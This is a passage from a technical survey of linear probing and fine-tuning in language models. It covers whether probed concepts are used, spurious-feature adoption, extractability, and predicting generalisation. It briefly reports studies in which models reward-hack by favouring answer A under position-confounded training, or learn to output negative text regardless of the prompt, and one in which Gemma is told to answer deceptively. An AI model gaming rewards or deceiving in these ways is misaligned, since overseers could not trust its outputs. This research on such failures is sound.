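| Truthfulness | 25 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 17 |

In Gemma, removing the probe-only features for toxicity lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next token. Removing the output-only features had almost no effect on the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that detecting a concept and producing text rely on separable mechanisms.

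The sorting method makes this result likely, since the probe-only features are those that the tracing did not find important for the next token. The experiment also lacked a control that removed random groups of features of the same size. Removing the shared features lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 66 points, slightly more than removing the probe-only ones, so much of what the probe reads does affect the output. For truthfulness, removing the shared features nearly eliminated the score and changed two thirds of the next tokens. Llama's results for truthfulness mean little, because that probe was only 55% accurate.

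The next token is also a narrow test of whether a model uses a concept like toxicity. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied truth using an output closer to the concept, the model's answer when judging whether statements were true or false. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and split its activations into sparse features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the answer responded to small changes in each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

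Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing probe-only features changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

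The small overlap probably understates how much the probe and the answer rely on the same features. A feature that aligns well with the probe's weights but is rarely active adds almost nothing to the probe's score. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by activity as well as alignment, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for features selected by alignment alone. It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so they may just make the model more likely to answer "True".

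### How removal and steering can mislead

Removing a direction can also remove a correlate of the concept. To take an extreme example, deleting the direction of the probe for harm that weights rudeness 4.5 times as heavily as harm leaves only (4.5 × harm − rudeness)/4.6. This preserves most of the information about harm and little about rudeness. If the model then refuses fewer requests, the experimenter might conclude that it was using harm when it was using rudeness.

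In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separately trained probes to check how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property and how little it changes another one. They tested BERT on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. No method was reliable at every layer, but changing a property's value, such as from singular to plural, was far more reliable than removing the property. Belinkov describes earlier work in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model got better at sentences designed to test verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found features the model uses.

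Later layers can also rebuild erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no words masked, probe accuracy on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had rebuilt most of the information, so the erasure's effect on the output may understate how much BERT uses parts of speech.

Another common intervention is steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), for example, pushes activations from one language towards another by up to 30 times the average distance between the two. It compares the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

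That control doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Suppose *s* = ŵ·*h* lies between −3 and 3 on ordinary text, and a later unit computes max(0, *s* − 10). The unit is always off on that text, and deleting ŵ changes nothing. Adding 20ŵ switches the unit on and may change the output a lot. A random vector of length 20 in 2,048 dimensions would typically change *s* by only about 0.4, so the unit would stay off. The steering experiment would pass its control even though the model never uses the direction on ordinary text. Steering is more convincing when it keeps *s* within its normal range and removing the direction also changes the output.

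### Use now and availability to fine-tuning

Harm can remain a training target even if a careful experiment finds that a pretrained model does not use the concept of harm that a probe reads from it, because fine-tuning can teach the model to use that concept. Canby and colleagues also distinguish between whether a model already uses a property and whether further training could make it do so. Ravichander and colleagues accept that probes can show what information is present for a later task, even if the original task never needed it.

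The distinction matters for fine-tuning. In a simple model, earlier layers write a concept *c* into the activations with strength *u*, and later layers read it with strength *v*, so it contributes *uvc* to the output. The gradient for *v* is proportional to *uc*, and the gradient for *u* to *vc*.

- If the concept is readable but unused, *u* is not zero and *v* is. Fine-tuning can start increasing *v* at the first step.
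- If the model already uses the concept, neither is zero, and fine-tuning can adjust both from the start.
- If both are zero, neither gets a gradient, and fine-tuning has to find another route.

A concept the model already uses therefore has a head start in fine-tuning, but learning can begin as long as a probe can read the concept. This fits the engineering sketch experiment, where fine-tuning on 400 examples closed most of the gap between what probes could read and what the models answered. Real networks have many routes from a concept to the output, so the simple model can't predict how many examples fine-tuning would need.

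A concept can also stay readable after it has become less important for reducing the pretraining loss. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the next-token loss gradient lay along the directions that probes use for a property, compared with the directions for random labels. In Pythia-1B, this measure peaked early for parts of speech and then fell, while probe selectivity remained high, so a probe on the finished model would not reveal the decline. The measure stayed above zero, which means the loss was still sensitive to parts of speech.

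Evidence that a model uses a concept is only partly reassuring, because the model may use it for the wrong purpose. For example, a pretrained model might use its concept of harm to write a convincing continuation of a threatening letter. Removing the concept would then change the output, even though the model has no tendency to refuse requests to write threats. The developer would still have to train it to refuse.

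Running the same removal tests on suspected correlates would also help. If rudeness already affects whether the model refuses a request and harm does not, rudeness starts with an advantage over harm, even if probes read both equally well.

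## Which of two features fine-tuning adopts

Even when probes can read two features from a model with high accuracy, fine-tuning may adopt only one of them. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model predicted that "the judge followed the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer followed the judge", because the two sentences contain the same words. Word overlap was a good clue in the training data, where 90% of the overlapping pairs had the answer "follows". Yet other researchers' probes identified who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

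*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the feature a model adopts depends on how easy the features are to learn relative to each other, and on how much of the training data contradicts the less reliable one.

### Separating two features that go together

In their design, a target feature *t* determines the correct label, and a spurious feature *s* usually accompanies it. The two features divide all possible examples into four groups. Here is the division with harm as the target, rudeness as the spurious feature, and refusal as label 1:

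| Group | Request | Correct label | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | Harmful and rude | 1 | (1 − *p*)/2 |
| neither | Harmless and polite | 0 | (1 − *p*)/2 |
| s-only | Harmless but rude | 0 | *p* |
| t-only | Harmful but polite | 1 | 0 |

The s-only rate, *p*, is the share of training examples that have only the spurious feature, which here means requests that are rude but harmless. When *p* is zero, refusing harmful requests and refusing rude ones fit the training data equally well. If *p* is above zero, a model that refuses based on rudeness alone gets the s-only examples wrong. After training, the experimenter measures errors on each group of examples separately.

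The training data contain no t-only examples, so refusing only requests that are both harmful and rude is a third rule that always fits perfectly. Only a test on t-only examples can reveal that a model has learned this rule.

The extractability of a feature is how easily a model learns to detect it. Lovering and colleagues measured it by description length, using the online code that Voita and Titov had applied to probes. If MDL(s) and MDL(t) are the code lengths for the two features, the relative extractability of the target is

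MDL(s) / MDL(t).

A value above 1 means that the target is easier to learn than the spurious feature.

### Four rules for a list of numbers

The first experiment used a small recurrent network without pretraining. Each input was a list of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The target was one of four rules:

| Target feature | MDL(s), kilobits | MDL(t), kilobits | Relative extractability |
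|---|---|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The list begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

Lovering and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 lists, of which 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% were s-only counterexamples, meaning they contained a 2 but not the target feature. At every rate, the network did better when the target was easier to extract relative to the 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, 200 counterexamples (0.1%) were enough to eliminate errors. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept relying on the 2 even when counterexamples made up a large share of the training data.

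This result is very clear, but the three hard rules test only an extreme case because they are so much harder than the spurious feature. Their code lengths are also difficult to compare. The last two rules have code lengths above 200 kilobits, which is what it takes to send the 200,000 labels without a classifier. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks.

### Twenty datasets of English sentences

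The main experiments tested pretrained models on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The targets were three rules of English, covering subject-verb agreement, words such as "ever", and sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". The spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words. Combining targets with spurious features gave 20 datasets, each starting from 2,000 training sentences.

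For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest s-only rate at which the model's test F-score exceeded 0.99. The F-score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. They then calculated the rank correlation between this rate and extractability across the 20 datasets. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation with relative extractability, because a target that is easier to extract should need fewer counterexamples.

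| Model | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone | MDL(s) / MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the ease of learning the target feature was by itself almost useless for predicting how much evidence the model needed. The ease of learning the spurious feature was a much better predictor. This is partly because the target features in the chosen datasets varied less in difficulty. In BERT, their code lengths ranged only from 93 to 443 bits, while those of the spurious features ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits. With more varied targets, the target's code length might have been a better predictor.

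When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models tended to learn the target even without counterexamples. So a model can ignore a spurious feature even when the training data do not rule it out.

The correlations for the four pretrained models are fairly robust. They range from −0.56 to −0.81 when the area under the loss curve replaces description length. In a later summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues correlate relative extractability with the average test score instead, and find values between 0.57 and 0.83. For the GloVe network, the correlation nearly disappears with either change. That network could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even in isolation.

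However, the 20 datasets share three grammatical rules and a few cues, so they are far from 20 independent tests. The language experiments also did not test models on t-only sentences, which were difficult to generate. A model with an F-score above 0.99 may therefore have learned the rule that requires both features. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. They suggest changing a feature's extractability through extra training, then checking whether the fine-tuned model relies on that feature more.

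### Extractability without a frozen probe

Lovering and colleagues computed description length "without freezing any parameters", training the whole model to detect each feature, so their results are not direct evidence about linear probes. They found that the speed at which the model learns each feature when fine-tuned on it alone predicts which one it adopts when the two occur together. In the language experiments, they estimated MDL(t) by training the model to tell "both" sentences from s-only ones, which is the same distinction it later has to learn from the mixed data.

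This makes the correlations less surprising and the score harder to interpret as a fact about the pretrained model. A low MDL(t) could mean that BERT already represented the rule or that BERT learned it quickly, and Donoway and colleagues point out that description length does not cleanly separate the two.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used linear classifiers on frozen, untrained networks, most of which processed images. Colour was the easiest feature to read from these networks, followed by shape and then texture. After they trained the networks on images where two features predicted the label equally well, colour was still easier to read than shape, and shape was still easier to read than texture. The less readable feature of the two was sometimes harder to read than before training.

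A second experiment tested the networks' behaviour on strings of 32 bits. A linear classifier could read the easy feature from the input, but the hard one required an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the networks relied more on the easy feature once it matched 80% of the time. They therefore lost some accuracy by using the feature that was easier to learn.

That experiment used a plain multilayer network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares such networks with small Transformers, the architecture of current language models, on similar artificial data. The Transformers were slightly less sensitive to how reliably a feature predicted the label and slightly more sensitive to how many bits it depended on. These results give no reason to expect ease of learning to matter less for Transformers.

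The probe has to be run before fine-tuning. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained linear probes to detect word overlap in BERT after fine-tuning. They measured how much an online code compressed the labels, where higher compression means that overlap is easier to extract. The factor was 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8 after one kind of training designed to stop BERT from relying on overlap. Yet on test pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, the second model was 75.3% accurate and the first 38.9%. A developer who probed only the fine-tuned models would have picked the wrong one as more dependent on overlap.

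### How many counterexamples a model needs

A model may represent a feature after much less pretraining than it needs to favour that feature in fine-tuning. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. When fine-tuned on a single grammatical feature, most of the models learned it almost perfectly, so they could detect it. But when a surface feature such as capitalisation fitted the same labels, all the models except the published one clearly favoured the surface feature, and even the published model adopted it much of the time.

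Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples, which is about 10, 30 or 100 of the roughly 10,000 sentences. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical feature between 10 and 30 counterexamples, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 30 and 100.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a few counterexamples can be enough. It treats a network as if it chose the rule with the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the extra bits that the rule's mistakes add for each label. As the amount of data grows, the shortest total shifts from an easy but unreliable rule to a harder but more accurate one.

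We can apply this to the four groups. A share (1 + *p*)/2 of the training examples have the spurious feature, and a fraction 2*p*/(1 + *p*) of those are counterexamples. If H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome in bits, relying on the spurious feature costs an extra

(1 + *p*)/2 × H(2*p*/(1 + *p*))

bits per label. Suppose the target takes 150 bits to learn and the spurious feature takes 12. These are BERT's code lengths for one of the agreement datasets, where particular opening words were the cue. The target becomes the cheaper rule once the extra bits add up to 138.

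| s-only rate | Extra bits per label | Training examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 13,300 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 1,950 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.376 | 370 | 37 |

The s-only rate varies by a factor of 100, but the number of counterexamples varies by a factor of less than three. So a developer checking whether the fine-tuning data contain enough evidence against rudeness may learn more from the number of polite harmful and rude harmless requests than from their percentage.

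Real networks are not ideal compressors, and Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of coloured digits, not on language models. The theory also predicts that more data can eventually hurt, because a network with enough examples will switch to a complicated spurious feature if that feature predicts the labels better than the target does.

Which feature a model adopts also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models trained on sentences that fit both a rule about grammatical structure and a rule about word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer models followed the structural rule every time and some never did, though the models differed only in random seed. Lovering and colleagues used three seeds for each setting, so their thresholds could easily miss such differences between seeds.

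### Reinforcement learning

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and learns from a score. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt had the target feature and negative text otherwise.

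In three of their six tasks, the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature. GPT-2 then earned a high reward on s-only prompts without having seen any counterexamples. The other three tasks needed more evidence as the target became harder to extract:

| Task | Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | s-only rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `film_vs_movie` | "Film" instead of "movie" | The prompt begins with "A" | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.01 |
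| `score` | A high rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.05 |
| `whitespace_count` | An even number of spaces near the start | An opening hyphen | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.5 |

The order is as predicted, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The first two tasks have nearly the same relative extractability, given the variation between runs. In the third, the model probably never learned the target. At a rate of 0.5, its reward on "both" prompts fell sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. Negative text is correct for three quarters of the training prompts, including every s-only one, so a high reward on s-only prompts does not show that the model was using the target.

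Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model did badly on "neither" prompts, because they judged that training had failed. But "neither" prompts also call for negative text, so this filter would keep a model that always writes negative text. On t-only prompts, which would expose such a model, the reward rose with the number of counterexamples in `score` but not in most tasks with a hard target.

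The experiments were small. Cruz and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated them with a larger GPT-2 and with toxicity in place of sentiment, but they reused the smaller model's description lengths for the larger one. They also considered only one spurious feature at a time.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small image-based agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then tested which objects the agents preferred. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Hermann and Lampinen found, so the ranking of features has to be measured for each kind of model and task. When a second stage of training used a goal that shared one feature with the first stage's goal, the agents came to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Likewise, training on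 harm may have less effect on a language model that has already learned to refuse rude requests in an earlier stage.

### Larger and more recent models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that larger models still adopt spurious features, but the experiments provide little evidence on whether extractability predicts which features they adopt. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using three training methods. They added irrelevant patterns, such as a date in every correct answer, to either 10% or 90% of the training data. Raising the share from 10% to 90% greatly reduced accuracy on some tasks, made no difference on others, and occasionally improved it. Larger models may have been more robust, though Shuieh and colleagues call this inconclusive.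 The uneven effects could be due to extractability, which they did not measure, or to differences between the tasks.

Even a capable model can adopt an easy feature when the training data contains no counterexamples to it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that language models came to favour answer A after training on questions where A was always correct. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the effect, but unevenly.

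Changing the training prompts can also reduce a model's reliance on a false pattern, without adding counterexamples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings. Tags in the prompt named the concepts, which made the false pattern easier to learn. The model's accuracy fell when the test data reversed this pattern. Training with prompts that instructed the model to rely on the pattern recovered most of the lost accuracy.

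A fine-tuned model may also learn both features. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) removed the smaller components of the weight changes that fine-tuning had made to three instruction-tuned models. On a dataset of online comments, this reduced the effect of the spurious feature by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The models had evidently learned much of the real task alongside the shortcut, so asking only which of the two features a model adopted can be misleading.

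### The same target with different rivals

BERT's code lengths for a single grammatical rule show how much the spurious feature matters. The rule concerns missing objects: "I know what you recognized" is acceptable, but "I know that you recognized" is not. Lovering and colleagues paired it with four different cues, and these are the results for the simpler sentences:

| Spurious feature | MDL(s), bits | MDL(t), bits | Relative extractability |
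|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 28 | 443 | 0.06 |
| Tense | 159 | 278 | 0.57 |
| Particular words | 297 | 223 | 1.3 |
| Singular or plural nouns | 3,421 | 299 | 11 |

BERT reached over 99% accuracy on the target in each of these datasets when it learned the target alone. Judged only by that accuracy, the four targets would look equally promising for training, although their relative extractability differs by a factor of about 180.

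Whether fine-tuning teaches a concept depends partly on which other features accompany it in the training data. A model may need many counterexamples to learn to recognise harm if harmful requests differ from harmless ones mainly in length, but none if the only other difference is hard for the model to detect. Matching the two sets of training examples on features such as length, as experimenters do for probes, can therefore make a concept easier to teach without changing the pretrained model.

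## How well fine-tuning generalises when the concept was readable beforehand

Even when only the intended concept fits the training data, a developer still needs to know how far the fine-tuned model will apply it beyond the training examples. Mehri and Schütze tested whether a linear probe can predict this before fine-tuning starts. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether probe accuracy indicates that a concept can serve as a training target, although they studied facts rather than goals.

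### Teaching a model that Paris is a crab

Mehri and Schütze start from a relation that a pretrained model has probably learned, such as the one between a place and its continent. They replace each continent with a random animal, so that Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra". In the new relation, Paris goes with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". The model cannot have learned these pairs in pretraining, but they group places exactly as the continents do.

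1. Split the places into fine-tuning subjects and held-out subjects, with at least four of the first kind and one of the second for each continent.
2. Fine-tune all the model's weights on sentences about the first group, such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab". The sentences describe an imaginary novel and never mention continents.
3. Ask about the held-out places in a new wording, and see whether the model prefers "crab" for Munich.

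Fine-tuning repeats each fact 80 times, and every model in the study learned its fine-tuning subjects perfectly. A model that had only memorised these facts would have to guess about Munich. To do better, it needs something its activations for Munich and Paris share. Mehri and Schütze call facts *active* if they support this kind of generalisation and *inert* if the model can only recall them.

They train the probe on the original model, using the fine-tuning subjects and their real continents. It takes the activation at the last token of the place's name in a sentence such as "Paris is located in". Principal component analysis finds the 16 directions in which these activations vary most, and each becomes one input to the probe:

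*z*ₖ = *v*ₖ·(*h* − μ) / σₖ.

Here *v*ₖ is the direction, μ is the average activation and σₖ is the standard deviation along *v*ₖ, so all 16 inputs have the same variance. Mehri and Schütze fixed one penalty on large weights in advance for all models and relations. They choose the layer by nested cross-validation, and don't use the held-out subjects to fit the probe or choose its layer. The final score is accuracy averaged over the answers, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common one.

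### The correlation across 70 relations

Mehri and Schütze ran this experiment on eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their 70 relations include a company's headquarters, the official language of a town's country, and a town's population band. They also measured recall, the original model's accuracy when it completes "Paris is located in" by choosing from the continents. For each model, they calculated how well probe accuracy and recall predict generalisation across the relations.

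| Predictor | Controlling for | Correlation with generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Nothing | 0.87–0.92 |
| Probe accuracy | Recall | 0.79–0.86 |
| Probe accuracy | Recall, number of answers, number of subjects, frequency of the subjects in text | 0.70–0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63–0.74 |
| Recall | Probe accuracy | 0.40–0.58 |

These correlations are strong in every model and hardly depend on the random choices in the design. In one model, replacing the animals with words from thirteen other categories gave correlations between 0.91 and 0.93.

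Recall still predicts something the probe does not. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which trains on dozens of labelled subjects, while the model gets a single prompt with no examples. But a developer who tests only recall by prompting the model would have the same disadvantage.

A probe can rank a shortlist less accurately than a correlation near 0.9 across such a mixed set suggests. Suppose the correlation is 0.90 over all relations, and a developer is choosing among concepts whose probe scores have only a third of the full spread. If generalisation scatters around the trend as much as it does in the full set, the correlation among those concepts is about 0.57.

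The models' mistakes provide more detailed evidence. Mehri and Schütze translated each wrong animal back into an answer, so that "zebra" for Munich became "Asia", and checked whether that answer was in the probe's or the original model's top three for the subject. If several explanations named the same wrong answer, they shared the credit equally. The probe's top three received credit for 21.5% of the 37,571 errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors. The original model's top three received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So the probe predicts something about individual subjects as well as about whole relations, although most of the credit goes to other explanations or to none.

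### Two missing baselines

Mehri and Schütze did not run a control task or probe an untrained copy of any model. The missing control task matters less here because each place appears only once in a relation, so memorised labels would not help on the held-out places.

The lack of an untrained baseline is a bigger omission, because names can contain clues to the answer. "British Railways Board" suggests a headquarters in London, and the spelling of a town's name often reveals the local language. Mehri and Schütze dropped two relations about spelling because the letters of the subject determine the answer, but weaker cues remain, and a probe on an untrained network might use them too. We therefore can't tell how much of the readable structure came from pretraining, or whether a probe's accuracy gain over an untrained network would predict generalisation better or worse than its raw accuracy.

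I expect raw accuracy to predict generalisation better, because fine-tuning, like the probe, can use the spelling of a name. If so, the probe would predict generalisation well even for relations the model had never learned. Its accuracy would support the last step of the inference, from readability to easy training, but not the claim that the model already holds the concept.

### Comparing models instead of concepts

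A developer might also want to choose between models for a fixed task. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tried to predict which models would do best after fine-tuning. They started with five pretrained models, including RoBERTa, and made damaged copies of four by training them further on scrambled text, for a total of 25 models. They probed twelve layers of each model for seven properties, such as tense and whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, which gave 84 accuracies per model. They then used linear regression on these accuracies to predict each model's score after fine-tuning on tasks such as detecting paraphrases.

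With three of the 84 accuracies, the regression's error was 42% to 81% smaller than with three random numbers, depending on the task. However, Zhu and colleagues chose those three by trying all 95,284 combinations, and they did no such search for the random baseline. Even if all 84 accuracies were noise, the best three would explain more than half of the variation in 25 scores, at least when the regression is fitted to all 25. Cross-validation makes it harder for noise to fit this well, but they chose the three by their cross-validated error.

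They report another result that needs no search, using the twelve layers' accuracies for a single property. Averaged over the six tasks, the error was 38% to 43% below the random baseline. That baseline is very weak, though. Each regression is fitted to 20 models, and with *k* irrelevant, normally distributed features its expected squared error is

(20 − 2) / (20 − *k* − 2)

times that of predicting the average score for every model. For *k* = 12 the ratio is 3, so the typical error is about 1.7 times as large. Predicting the average would therefore already count as a 42% reduction, and the typical regression did about as well as that. Some did much better. Probes for whether a subject is singular or plural gave a 79% reduction when predicting scores on judging grammaticality, but on judging whether one sentence follows from another they did worse than random numbers.

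The models also differed mainly in how badly scrambled text had damaged them, so the probes may have been measuring that damage. The study is better evidence that probing takes much less compute than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 hours of GPU time, while probing took 0.7 hours of GPU time and 1.3 hours of CPU time. The study also gives only a weak reason to prefer a more complex probe. When Zhu and colleagues used only logistic regression, a linear probe, the best reductions averaged 66%. The two kinds of classifier they recommend averaged 70% for a small multilayer network and 69% for a random forest of 100 decision trees.

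### Reachability

Training a model briefly is also a way to find out how well it learns. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, with checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2 7B. They used reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems that they generated from templates. The model writes four answers to a problem, each answer earns a reward of 0 or 1, and the update makes the better-rewarded answers more likely.

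The model solved 3.5% of the problems both after 462 billion tokens of pretraining and after 839 billion. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints for 500 steps, rewarding correct answers. The best of four runs reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. Even the worst run from the later checkpoint, at 16.5%, beat the best run from the earlier one. Accuracy before this training did not show the large difference in how well the two checkpoints could learn.

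Mao and colleagues call what training can attain from a given starting point its *reachability*:

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over *A* of E[*J*(*A*_B(θ₀; *U*))].

θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, *A* is any of the permitted training procedures, B is the training budget, *U* is the randomness in training and *J* is the score afterwards. Reachability is thus the highest expected score that a permitted procedure can attain within the budget. Like V-information, it depends on which learners the experimenter allows.

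Rewarding correct answers raises the same problem as training a probe on labels, because the model may learn the task from the rewards. Mao and colleagues therefore also tried rewarding each answer according to a fair coin toss. Given the problem *X* and the history *H* of the training run, the reward *R* then carries no information about *C*, whether the answer is correct, so I(*R*; *C* | *H*, *X*) = 0.

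Rewards set by coin toss cannot teach the model which answers are right. Suppose two runs have the same starting weights, problems and random draws, but different answer keys. The model gives the same first answers in both runs, and the coin tosses give those answers the same rewards, so the updates and the next answers are also the same. The runs stay identical to the end, even if one of the keys is completely wrong.

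Accuracy can nevertheless rise. Some random updates reinforce useful behaviour, and the prompt tells the model what kind of task it faces. Mao and colleagues describe three regimes in the model's development:

| Regime | Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct answers rewarded | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
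| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

Mid-training is a later stage with more carefully chosen data, which in this case included similar arithmetic problems.

The third regime is the least secure. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The results also depend heavily on how answers are scored. Mao and colleagues accepted a correct number in almost any format, and by this standard fifteen of the mid-training runs with random rewards ended at 50% or higher. Eleven of those fifteen scored zero when the answer had to be on a separate line, as the prompt requested.

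The scoring method may also affect measured accuracy before training. One OLMo-3 checkpoint's accuracy rose from 15.5% to 53% when the scorer ignored everything after the first answer, because the model had gone on to write further questions. So two checkpoints that both score 3.5% may already differ in how many problems they can solve.

Reachability and probing both test for abilities that a model's current answers do not show, and both can reveal how much a learner gets from limited training. But a linear probe tests one layer for one property without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so its success doesn't show where the useful information was or whether training had to build part of the ability. Mao and colleagues did not compare their results with linear probes on the same checkpoints, so we do not know whether a probe would have detected the difference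 between the two checkpoints that scored 3.5%.

### Fine-tuning as a second learner on the same features

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn the task itself rather than detect what the model already represents. This can be an advantage when the probe is used to predict the results of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is also supervised learning that starts from the same activations.

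Mehri and Schütze's experiment fits this argument well. Their probe learns continents and the fine-tuned model learns animals, but a softmax probe treats its labels as arbitrary symbols. If we replaced "Europe" with "crab" in its training data, its predictions would be the same apart from the name. The cross-validated score is therefore a small linear learner's accuracy on the same problem the model is later fine-tuned on, with almost the same training subjects. Recall is a worse predictor, perhaps because it involves no learning from examples.

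The mathematics of fine-tuning makes the connection more precise. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) considers a model whose output is *V*φ(*x*) + *b*, where φ(*x*) is the final activation for input *x*, *V* is a matrix of output weights and *b* is a vector of constants. Let *D*(*x*) be the matrix of derivatives of φ(*x*) with respect to the weights of the earlier layers, and *I* the identity matrix. After a small training step on example *x*ᵢ, the change in the output for *x* is proportional to the error on *x*ᵢ multiplied by

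(φ(*x*)·φ(*x*ᵢ) + 1) *I* + *V D*(*x*) *D*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ *V*ᵀ.

The first term is exactly what we would get by training a linear probe on φ with gradient descent. It transfers what the model learns about Paris to Munich if their activations are similar. The second term comes from changes in the earlier layers. If *V* starts near zero, as it often does for a new output layer, the second term is initially small and fine-tuning begins almost like training a probe.

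If the expression stays roughly constant during training, fine-tuning behaves like a linear learner with fixed features, which theorists call the kernel regime. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) derives conditions for this behaviour and examines how far it occurs in 14 language tasks. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), final-layer probe accuracy matches the network's test accuracy in this regime, but no longer does when the network learns new features. Strictly, the two should match only if the second term is also unimportant, since a final-layer probe has no equivalent term.

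### Where the forecast can fail

Probe accuracy is least reliable as a predictor of how well fine-tuning will generalise when the probe builds the concept from simpler features. Suppose a request is harmful only if it concerns a dangerous subject and also asks for instructions, and the model's activations represent each of these features but not their combination. A linear probe can add the values of the two features and set a threshold that only requests with both exceed. The probe will be accurate even though the model didn't represent harmfulness itself.

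Fine-tuning could learn the same sum, but possibly not in the time available. If the two parts are uncorrelated and we train a linear output by gradient descent on squared error, then after *t* steps the weight on a part with variance σ² has covered a share

1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ

of the distance from zero to its final value, where η is the learning rate. If ησ² is 0.01 for the dangerous subject and 0.0001 for the request for instructions, the shares after 100 steps are 63% and 1%. At that point, the model responds almost entirely to the subject and may refuse a question about the history of explosives.

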